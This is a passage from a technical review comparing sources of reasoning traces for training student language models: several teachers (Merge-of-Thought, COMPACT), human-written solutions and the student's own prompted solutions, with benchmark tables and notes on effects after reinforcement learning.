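Shen, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Merge-of-Thought Distillation*, ran much of the comparison missing from the experiments by Zhang and colleagues. They trained a separate student on traces from each of four teachers (QwQ, Qwen3-32B, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1) and another on all four teachers' traces together. Each teacher wrote 16 solutions to each of 200 problems, and the researchers kept one random correct solution per problem from each teacher for training.

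The students were three Qwen3 models that could already reason well, and the problems came from two collections, BOBA and s1K. The table gives average accuracy on the 2024 and 2025 AIME. I calculated the averages over the four single-teacher students from their individual scores.

| Student and problems | Before | Average single teacher | Best single teacher | All four together | Merge-of-Thought |
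|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, BOBA | 71.5% | 69.7% | 71.9% | 72.5% | 74.5% |
| 14B, BOBA | 74.6% | 74.7% | 77.0% | 75.9% | 78.1% |
| 30B, BOBA | 75.8% | 77.1% | 78.7% | 76.7% | 80.6% |
| 8B, s1K | 71.5% | 70.3% | 72.1% | 73.2% | 74.6% |
| 14B, s1K | 74.6% | 74.3% | 76.6% | 76.3% | 78.7% |
| 30B, s1K | 75.8% | 76.4% | 77.6% | 76.5% | 79.2% |

Training on all four teachers beat the average single teacher in five of the six rows, once by only 0.02 points. It beat the best single teacher only for the 8B student. Mixing would therefore usually have been better than picking one teacher at random, but a developer who knew the best teacher for a larger student would have done better to use it alone.

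When the mixture loses to the best single teacher, the gap is only 0.3 to 2.0 points, or 3 to 19 of the 960 attempts behind each score. Selection probably explains some of this gap. Shen and colleagues saved five versions of each student and chose among them by AIME score, so the best single-teacher score is the highest of 20, while the mixture's is the highest of five. The mixture's student also saw each trace only 20 to 24 times, instead of 80 to 100, because every student trained for 250 steps and the mixture had about four times as many traces.

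DeepSeek-R1 was clearly a poor fit as a teacher. It came last in all six rows, and its students always ended up less accurate than before fine-tuning. The 8B student fell from 71.5% to 64.0% on the BOBA problems, even though DeepSeek-R1 scores 74.9% on the same tests. The other three teachers are Qwen models, like the students, and their ranking is much less certain because the top two were often within half a point of each other. These small differences only weakly support the claim by Shen and colleagues that the best teacher changes with the student and the problems.

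Their own method, Merge-of-Thought, combines the teachers after training instead of mixing their traces:

1. Make four copies of the student and train each copy for 50 steps on a different teacher's traces.
2. Average the parameters of the four copies to get a single model.
3. Start again from that model, for five rounds in total.

If $\theta^{(t-1)}$ is the student at the start of round $t$ and $\Delta_k$ is the change that teacher $k$'s traces make to its parameters, the result with $K$ teachers is

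$$\theta^{(t)} = \theta^{(t-1)} + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Delta_k$$

If all four copies raise a parameter by 0.04, the merged student keeps the full increase. If only one does, the increase shrinks to 0.01, and if one copy raises the parameter while another lowers it by the same amount, the changes cancel. Averaging therefore mostly preserves what the teachers have in common.

Merge-of-Thought scored highest in every row, 1.2 to 2.6 points above the best single teacher. It had up to 1,000 training steps across its copies, compared with 250 for the other students, though many single-teacher students peaked well before their last step. Including the badly fitting teacher, DeepSeek-R1, also did no harm on the BOBA problems, where the merged students scored slightly higher with it than without it, by 0.2 to 0.6 points.

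Favoring what the teachers share could be a drawback for a student that will go on to reinforcement learning, because a solution route that only one teacher uses might fade along with that teacher's quirks. The merged student could still have kept such routes, since single parameters don't correspond to routes, but Shen and colleagues report only average accuracy, which doesn't show whether it did.

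### Giving each teacher a different weight on each problem

Cui, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *The Whole Is Greater Than the Sum of Its Parts*, argue that averaging parameters wastes useful differences between teachers. Their method, COMPACT, trains one student on all the teachers' traces but changes the weight of each trace according to how well it suits the student at that moment. The score for teacher $k$'s trace combines three measurements:

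$$s_k = \beta_1 I_k + \beta_2 C_k - \beta_3 D_k, \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{e^{s_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

$I_k$ is higher if the trace raises the probability the student assigns to the correct answer, especially at words such as "therefore" and "wait". $C_k$ is higher if the trace resembles the other teachers' traces, as measured by the student's internal vectors. $D_k$ is the student's average loss on the trace, so a trace to which the student assigns very low probability gets less weight. With $\tau = 1$, four traces that score 1, 0, 0 and −1 get weights of 53%, 20%, 20% and 7%.

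Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 77.2% on MATH-500 before training, 81.6% after Merge-of-Thought and 82.7% after COMPACT. On the science questions of GPQA-Diamond, the corresponding scores were 30.3%, 37.9% and 46.4%. With Llama-3.1-8B, Merge-of-Thought scored 50.8% on MATH-500, lower than both ordinary distillation (52.6%) and COMPACT (53.6%).

With the 1.5B student, COMPACT scored 56.2% on MATH-500 and another multi-teacher method scored 58.1%, although Cui and colleagues state that COMPACT beat every other method on the mathematics tests. They also left the other methods at their original settings, so the comparisons don't control for the amount of training.

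Like merging, COMPACT's second measurement, $C_k$, could penalise correct solutions that use an unusual method. Suppose three teachers count the two-digit numbers containing a 7 by adding two groups and removing the overlap, while a fourth subtracts the numbers without a 7 from the total. The fourth solution is correct and adds a second method, but it would probably score lower on $C_k$ because it differs from the others. The measurement is meant to filter out mistakes, but an answer checker can often do that without penalising unusual methods.

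### Length can matter more than disagreement

Gao and colleagues looked directly for conflict between teachers and found little sign that it was the main problem. They used on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own answers and a teacher rates each token. Their three teachers specialised in mathematics, code and following instructions, and each prompt went to the teacher for its subject.

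A single student taught by all three teachers averaged 28.05%, while three separate students, each tested only on its own subject, averaged 31.55%. Differences in answer length were a larger problem than disagreement over individual tokens, which by Gao and colleagues' measure "does not appear to be the dominant bottleneck". Prompts about following instructions made up 20.3% of the total, but their short answers supplied only 0.99% of the tokens the student learned from. Balancing the subjects by tokens, together with two other corrections, raised the combined student's average to 31.24%.

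This is weak evidence about mixing ordinary traces. All three teachers started from the same fine-tuned model and never taught the same prompt, so they had little opportunity to conflict. Four unrelated teachers solving the same problem could conflict much more.

The problem with length probably does carry over to ordinary fine-tuning, where longer traces also supply more of the training text. If two teachers supply 1,000 traces each, averaging 2,000 and 8,000 tokens, the second teacher writes 80% of the training text, and the student would mostly learn that teacher's habits. If the second teacher suits the student badly, the mixture could do much worse than the first teacher alone, even if their methods don't conflict.

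### Why several teachers helped in other experiments

Zhang and colleagues found large gains from using several teachers, which seems to contradict these results. Their usual single teacher may be part of the explanation, because it had learned from DeepSeek-R1-0528's output. Shen and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1's traces made Qwen3 models worse, and Zhang and colleagues also used Qwen3 students. Adding Qwen teachers may have helped by reducing the share of poorly matched traces. This can't fully explain the gains, since twelve teachers also beat Qwen3-14B alone on puzzles.

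The studies also differ in what they measured:

| Study | What the student learned from | Amount of data in the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Guha and colleagues | Long traces | No mixture of teachers |
| Tian and colleagues | Long traces | No mixture of teachers |
| *Exploring Knowledge Purification in Multi-Teacher Knowledge Distillation for LLMs* | Short rationales | More rationales, same total weight |
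| Li and colleagues | Long and short traces | Same set of 7,500 problems |
| Shen and colleagues | Long traces | Four times the traces, same number of steps |
| Cui and colleagues | Long and short traces | Not matched between methods |
| Gao and colleagues | Its own answers, rated by teachers | One teacher per prompt |

All seven report accuracy, and none reports coverage after a later stage of reinforcement learning. Accuracy and coverage can favor different training sets. Suppose a test is split evenly between two types of problem. The best teacher's student solves one type 90% of the time and never solves the other, for an accuracy of 45%, while a student of two teachers solves both types 35% of the time. The second student is ten points less accurate, but within eight attempts it would solve 97% of the problems instead of 50%. In reinforcement learning, it would also have more than three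 times as many groups of attempts that contain both correct and incorrect answers to learn from.

It is unknown whether real mixtures behave like this, but the ranking of two training sets can reverse during reinforcement learning, as it did in the telecommunications experiment. The small losses that Shen and colleagues found could reverse in the same way. A reversal seems much less likely for a loss of ten points or more, which a teacher as unsuitable as Phi-4-reasoning-plus might cause.

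A developer could reasonably train the student on a small set of traces from each candidate teacher, drop any teacher that clearly makes the student worse, and mix traces from the rest. The test should include a short run of reinforcement learning if the developer has the resources.

### Who wrote the traces in open collections

The people who publish a collection of traces have already chosen the teacher for everyone who downloads it. Several large collections from 2025 have only one:

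| Collection | Approximate size | Teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Bespoke-Stratos-17K | 17,000 | DeepSeek-R1 |
| OpenThoughts-114K | 114,000 | DeepSeek-R1 |
| OpenThoughts3-1.2M | 1.2 million | QwQ-32B |
| AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled | 1.89 million | AM-Thinking-v1 |
| Its Qwen3 counterpart | 1.89 million | Qwen3-235B-A22B |

Details of the first three come from Guha and colleagues, and details of the last two come from Tian and colleagues. Combining collections with different teachers doesn't necessarily give the student several solutions to the same problem, because the collections may also contain different problems.

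The last two collections are an exception because they contain traces for the same prompts. A researcher could use them to compare training on each teacher alone with training on an equal mixture, using the same reinforcement learning afterward in every case.

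## Human-written and self-generated solutions compared with distilled ones

A student model can also learn from solutions written by people or by itself. People have published worked solutions to competition problems for decades, and a collection by many authors probably covers more methods than one model's output does. However, human solutions are often poor examples of long reasoning. The student's own solutions should suit it well, but it can write them only for problems it can already solve.

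### What human solutions leave out

People usually write up a solution after solving the problem, for a reader who can fill in the gaps. To count the two-digit numbers that contain a 7, a person might write only "90 − 8 × 9 = 18". This uses a good method, but it leaves out how the author found it and any failed attempts.

*Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation* (Mendes, Park and Ritter, 2026) describes expert solutions as didactic. The solutions skip steps that a reader can infer, with phrases such as "solving with the quadratic formula, we obtain", and contain no backtracking or self-correction. *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (Du, Kisačanin and colleagues, 2025) notes that people often state a conclusion before the steps that support it. For example, a person might start by stating that a triangle is equilateral, while a model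 might first find that angles A and B are equal, then that B and C are, before reaching that conclusion.

Fine-tuning on solutions that skip steps can teach the student to state results without working them out, which won't help on a new problem. If the student gives the result of a missing calculation a probability of 0.001, that token adds 6.9 to the loss, and the student can reduce this by learning to state the result directly. Mendes and colleagues saw this pattern when they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on human solutions to 417 old AIME problems that it had failed in all 32 attempts. Its scores rose on those problems, but its coverage on new ones fell below that of the model before fine-tuning.

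Human solutions could therefore contain more methods than distilled ones and still be worse training data. Nobody seems to have measured the variety of human and model solutions to the same problems, so it is a guess that human solutions contain more methods. The wiki that supplied the 417 solutions often lists several people's solutions to one problem, so a researcher could use a measure such as Reasoning Path Divergence to compare their variety with that of an equal number of model solutions.

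### Fifty human solutions against fifty from a model

Du and colleagues ran the most direct comparison. Volunteers with math competition experience solved 50 problems from an online forum, and the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview solved the same 50. The volunteers' first version already explained their thinking in detail, and they then revised it three times. They first added headings such as "But wait..." where they met an obstacle, then added simple special cases, and finally put the steps in the order someone might discover them.

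The student was Qwen2.5-32B, tested on 256 competition problems with 64 attempts at each. The last column gives the share of problems where the most common of the 64 answers was correct.

| Source of solutions | Solutions | Average tokens | pass@1 | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, first version | 50 | 2,679 | 5.51% | 15.23% |
| People, obstacles marked | 50 | 2,840 | 5.04% | 13.28% |
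| People, special cases added | 50 | 3,088 | 3.88% | 10.94% |
| People, steps reordered | 50 | 3,171 | 4.47% | 13.28% |
| Last version, edited by a model | 50 | 1,367 | 10.03% | 15.62% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 2,499 | 1,162 | 12.26% | 14.84% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50 | 3,444 | 19.29% | 33.59% |

Training on QwQ's traces led to 3.5 times the pass@1 of the best human version. Length doesn't explain the gap, since QwQ traces averaging 2,421 tokens, shorter than any of the four human versions, led to 19.67%. Correctness doesn't explain it either, since 50 QwQ traces with wrong answers led to 21.21%. Removing QwQ's ten most common phrases of the "but wait" kind also made little difference (18.70%), which fits with the finding that it didn't help when volunteers added such phrases to their solutions.

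Du and colleagues suspect that the volunteers' differing styles made their solutions harder to learn from. Their evidence is that pass@1 rose from 4.47% to 10.03% after a model edited the solutions, making the style more consistent. But the editing also removed more than half the text and replaced some of the volunteers' wording with a Qwen model's. A better test of whether having many authors hurts would use 50 solutions by one volunteer, or 50 traces from several reasoning models.

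QwQ and the student both come from the Qwen team, so QwQ's traces may also have suited the student better. That can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct comes from the same team, and even 50 times as many of its solutions led to a much lower score.

The experiment provides little evidence about variety of method. When Du and colleagues trained the student on five QwQ solutions to each of 10 problems, instead of one to each of 50, pass@1 was 21.19% and the majority-vote score barely changed. With so few examples, the student seems to learn a way of working more than a set of methods. The comparison also doesn't measure results after reinforcement learning, or coverage, which a wider range of human methods would be most likely to improve.

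### Human solutions followed by reinforcement learning

No controlled experiment seems to have compared human-written and distilled traces after the same reinforcement learning. *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It compared human solutions with traces that the student, Qwen3-4B-2507-Instruct, wrote itself, using 4,428 Olympiad-level training problems with human reference solutions. Fine-tuning directly on the human solutions led to substantially lower accuracy, both before and after reinforcement learning, than fine-tuning on traces the student wrote with those solutions as hints.

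To use a solution as a hint, Wu and colleagues showed the student the first 80% of its sentences and asked it to solve the problem from the beginning. With 64 attempts per problem, the student solved 70.82% of the problems with hints and 68.58% without. It solved 5.85% of all the problems only with hints and 3.61% only without them. It then trained on its correct solutions to hard problems, written with and without hints. These are average accuracies over the 2024 and 2025 AIME and BeyondAIME, a harder test:

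| Fine-tuning | Before RL | After RL, groups of 16 | After RL, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 51.2% | 55.8% |
| The student's unaided solutions | 46.7% | 53.0% | 55.8% |
| Unaided and hinted solutions | 46.4% | 53.7% | 57.3% |

With groups of 16, training on unaided solutions raised the final average by 1.8 points. With groups of 64 it made no difference, perhaps because a larger group is more likely to include a rare correct attempt, but the hinted solutions kept a lead of 1.5 points. That lead is small for tests of 30 to 100 problems, but Wu and colleagues also found that the benefit of hints persisted as the number of attempts per problem grew, while the benefit of unaided solutions shrank. This is consistent with the human solutions having helped the student solve problems it could not solve before.

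Mendes and colleagues also had the student expand human solutions in its own words. For reasoning models, the student proposes each token, and a copy of it that is given the expert solution replaces any token to which it assigns too low a probability. Training on fewer than 1,000 expanded solutions raised pass@128 by up to 31%. When the student was given only the final answer and generated the reasoning itself, training on the results lowered its coverage. The human reasoning therefore seems to have helped beyond supplying the answer, although the successful method also used a different loss. Mendes and colleagues did not apply reinforcement learning after this training.

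A known solution can also narrow the student's attempts. In *POPE* (2026), a student trained on traces that began with a short piece of a known solution and continued with the student's own correct reasoning. Its token entropy collapsed during later reinforcement learning, and it solved fewer hard problems than a student that received the same kind of guidance during reinforcement learning. This may be because the traces copied the opening of the solution, whereas the student models in Wu and colleagues' study wrote the whole trace themselves. Since the other student in *POPE* also received guidance, the result doesn't show that the fine-tuning was worse than reinforcement learning without any guidance.

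Human solutions can also be used to improve traces that a model has written. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026) proposes that a second model compare the first model's solution with a human one and insert hints into the trace in the first model's style. The first model would then continue the trace.

Human annotators edited the cold-start data that DeepSeek-R1 trained on before reinforcement learning, cleaning up traces from an earlier model, R1-Zero, whose reasoning was often hard to read. The model from each intermediate round of reinforcement learning then wrote solutions for fine-tuning the original model again, according to *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*. So DeepSeek-R1's success is not evidence for human-written reasoning. It's also impossible to say what the editors contributed without a version trained on the same traces unedited.

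### Leading a model through different approaches

RRV and colleagues looked for variety in the student's own solutions. They took 64 problem-solving approaches from George Pólya's *How to Solve It*, such as working backward or first solving a simpler, related problem. They gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct a description of one approach with four examples and had it generate 128 answers to a question. A checker discarded the wrong answers, and a second model picked the remaining one that best followed the approach. They repeated this for every approach on 7,112 of GSM8K's school-level word problems.

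The same Llama model then trained on between 1 and 64 of these solutions per question before GRPO on harder mathematics problems. To explain why this might help, RRV and colleagues calculate how much one update changes the probability of a token that the student has sampled. With learning rate $\eta$ and advantage $A$, the change is approximately

$$\eta A\,\epsilon^2 \quad\text{or}\quad \eta A\,\frac{1}{N}\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)$$

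The first expression applies when the student gives the token a probability of $1-\epsilon$, and the second when it splits its probability evenly between $N$ tokens. If the student gives its opening a probability of 99%, the change is $0.0001\,\eta A$. If it splits its probability evenly, the change is $0.25\,\eta A$ for two openings and $0.059\,\eta A$ for sixteen. A student that nearly always uses the same opening therefore changes very little when that opening fails. When one of several equally likely openings fails, most of the probability it loses goes to the others. This calculation applies regardless of who wrote the solutions, and also to tokens that differ only in wording.

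These are the averages over six mathematics benchmarks, with the Vendi score as an estimate of the number of distinct solutions per question:

| Approaches per question | Vendi score | pass@64 before RL | pass@64 after RL | pass@1 after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | – | 46.30% | 44.22% | 16.87% |
| 2 | 1.99 | 47.38% | 43.04% | 17.11% |
| 4 | 3.87 | 47.04% | 43.97% | 17.18% |
| 8 | 7.44 | 46.80% | 44.09% | 16.75% |
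| 16 | 13.81 | 47.67% | 48.09% | 18.35% |
| 32 | 24.16 | 47.98% | 45.21% | 17.32% |
| 64 | 40.56 | 48.17% | 47.62% | 17.91% |

Reinforcement learning lowered coverage in every row except the one with 16 approaches, where coverage rose by 0.4 points. That student finished 3.9 points ahead of the student without fine-tuning, mostly because it avoided the other student's loss of coverage during reinforcement learning.

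With two, four or eight approaches, coverage after reinforcement learning was slightly lower than with no fine-tuning. With 32, it was also lower than the 45.69% reached by a student trained on one ordinary self-generated solution per question. RRV and colleagues suggest that 16 worked best because each rollout group also had 16 attempts and could include most of the approaches. This explanation isn't quite right, because a student choosing at random would use about 10 different approaches per group on average if it had 16 to choose from, and about 14 if it had 64. Results from a second student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, give the idea some support, since it had groups of eight and did best with eight approaches on three of four benchmarks. But the dip at 32 could also mean that random variation in training shifts these scores by two or three points.

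Students trained on more approaches also saw more text. Every student trained for 444 steps, but each step covered 32 solutions in the two-approach condition and 1,024 in the 64-approach condition. A separate test gave two students the same number of solutions. One trained on 16 approaches to each of 463 questions, and the other on one solution to each of 7,408 questions. After reinforcement learning, the 16-approach student had higher pass@k at every k, by an average of about 7% in relative terms. This is better evidence that training on several solutions per problem helps, though the other student's solutions came from ordinary sampling without any prompted approach.

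RRV and colleagues also report that reinforcement learning taught the student to combine approaches. A judge model found more than one approach in 17 of 30 answers (56.7%) after reinforcement learning, compared with 7 (23.3%) before it. Combining approaches doesn't guarantee a better solution. Their published example restates the problem, works through 13 steps and considers an analogous problem, but gives a probability of 35/128 instead of the correct 115/256.

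### Sixteen prompted approaches against sixteen QwQ traces

To compare this with distillation, RRV and colleagues sampled 16 traces per question from QwQ-32B, fine-tuned the same base model on them and applied reinforcement learning. The QwQ traces had a Vendi score of 10.95, against 13.81 for the student's own 16 approaches. After reinforcement learning, the student trained on its own solutions had higher pass@64 and similar or higher pass@1 than the one trained on QwQ traces.

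This doesn't show that a student's own solutions are more varied than a teacher's, because the Llama model had instructions to use 16 different approaches, while QwQ just answered each question 16 times. Two more training sets, one of QwQ's solutions with the same 16 instructions and one of the Llama model's with none, would separate the effect of the model from that of the prompting. QwQ might well produce the most varied set if it had the instructions too.

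Some of the instructions also have little to do with method. One tells the model to write with determination and hope, and the example solution halves 48 and adds the result to 48 in a cheerful tone. RRV and colleagues compute the Vendi score from embeddings of whole solutions, so writing the same calculation in a more optimistic tone can raise the score. They subtract each question's average embedding, which removes the shared topic but not the differences in tone.

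The QwQ traces were also probably a poor fit for this 3-billion-parameter student, since Li and colleagues found that students of that size learn more from short traces. RRV and colleagues describe the student's answers after distillation as more verbose and repetitive, and they cut off answers at 3,072 tokens during reinforcement learning. A student that writes long answers would lose rewards under that limit even if it had learned more methods.

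### What each source offers

| Trace source | Variety of methods | New ability | Fit to the student | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One teacher | Limited by its habits, unless the developer selects or prompts for variety | Much, if the teacher is stronger | Depends on the pair | Low, with many published traces |
| Several teachers | Higher if the teachers really differ | Much, if they are stronger | Uneven | Higher if the developer has to run each teacher |
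| People | Probably high, but unmeasured | Much, even on problems that no model solves | Poor without rewriting | Free on forums, very high for new expert work |
| The student | Limited to what it can already do | Little | Close | Many attempts for each solution kept |

The clearest advantage of a stronger teacher is that it can give a model new abilities. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version trained by reinforcement learning and a version distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and concludes that only distillation can take a model beyond the reasoning capacity of its base. Deng and colleagues likewise found that more problems remained unsolvable for a model trained by reinforcement learning than for a distilled one. The distillation from DeepSeek-R1 needed only one teacher, and *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*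 (2025) also used a single teacher, without filtering its traces.

Training a student model on its own solutions can't teach it a method it never produces. RRV and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest that their training mostly brings out approaches the model learned in pre-training. That would explain why Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the stronger of their two models, gained nothing from this training before reinforcement learning. Its average pass@64 was 51.39% without the training and at most 50.50% after training on the prompted solutions.

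The resources each kind of solution requires are harder to compare. Mendes and colleagues write that a new expert solution to a very hard problem could cost more than $1,000, or over $1 million for 1,000 solutions. RRV and colleagues had to generate about 58 million short answers with a small model to get their full set of 64 approaches. Sixteen QwQ traces for each of the same questions total only about 114,000, though each trace is longer and comes from a model roughly ten times the size.
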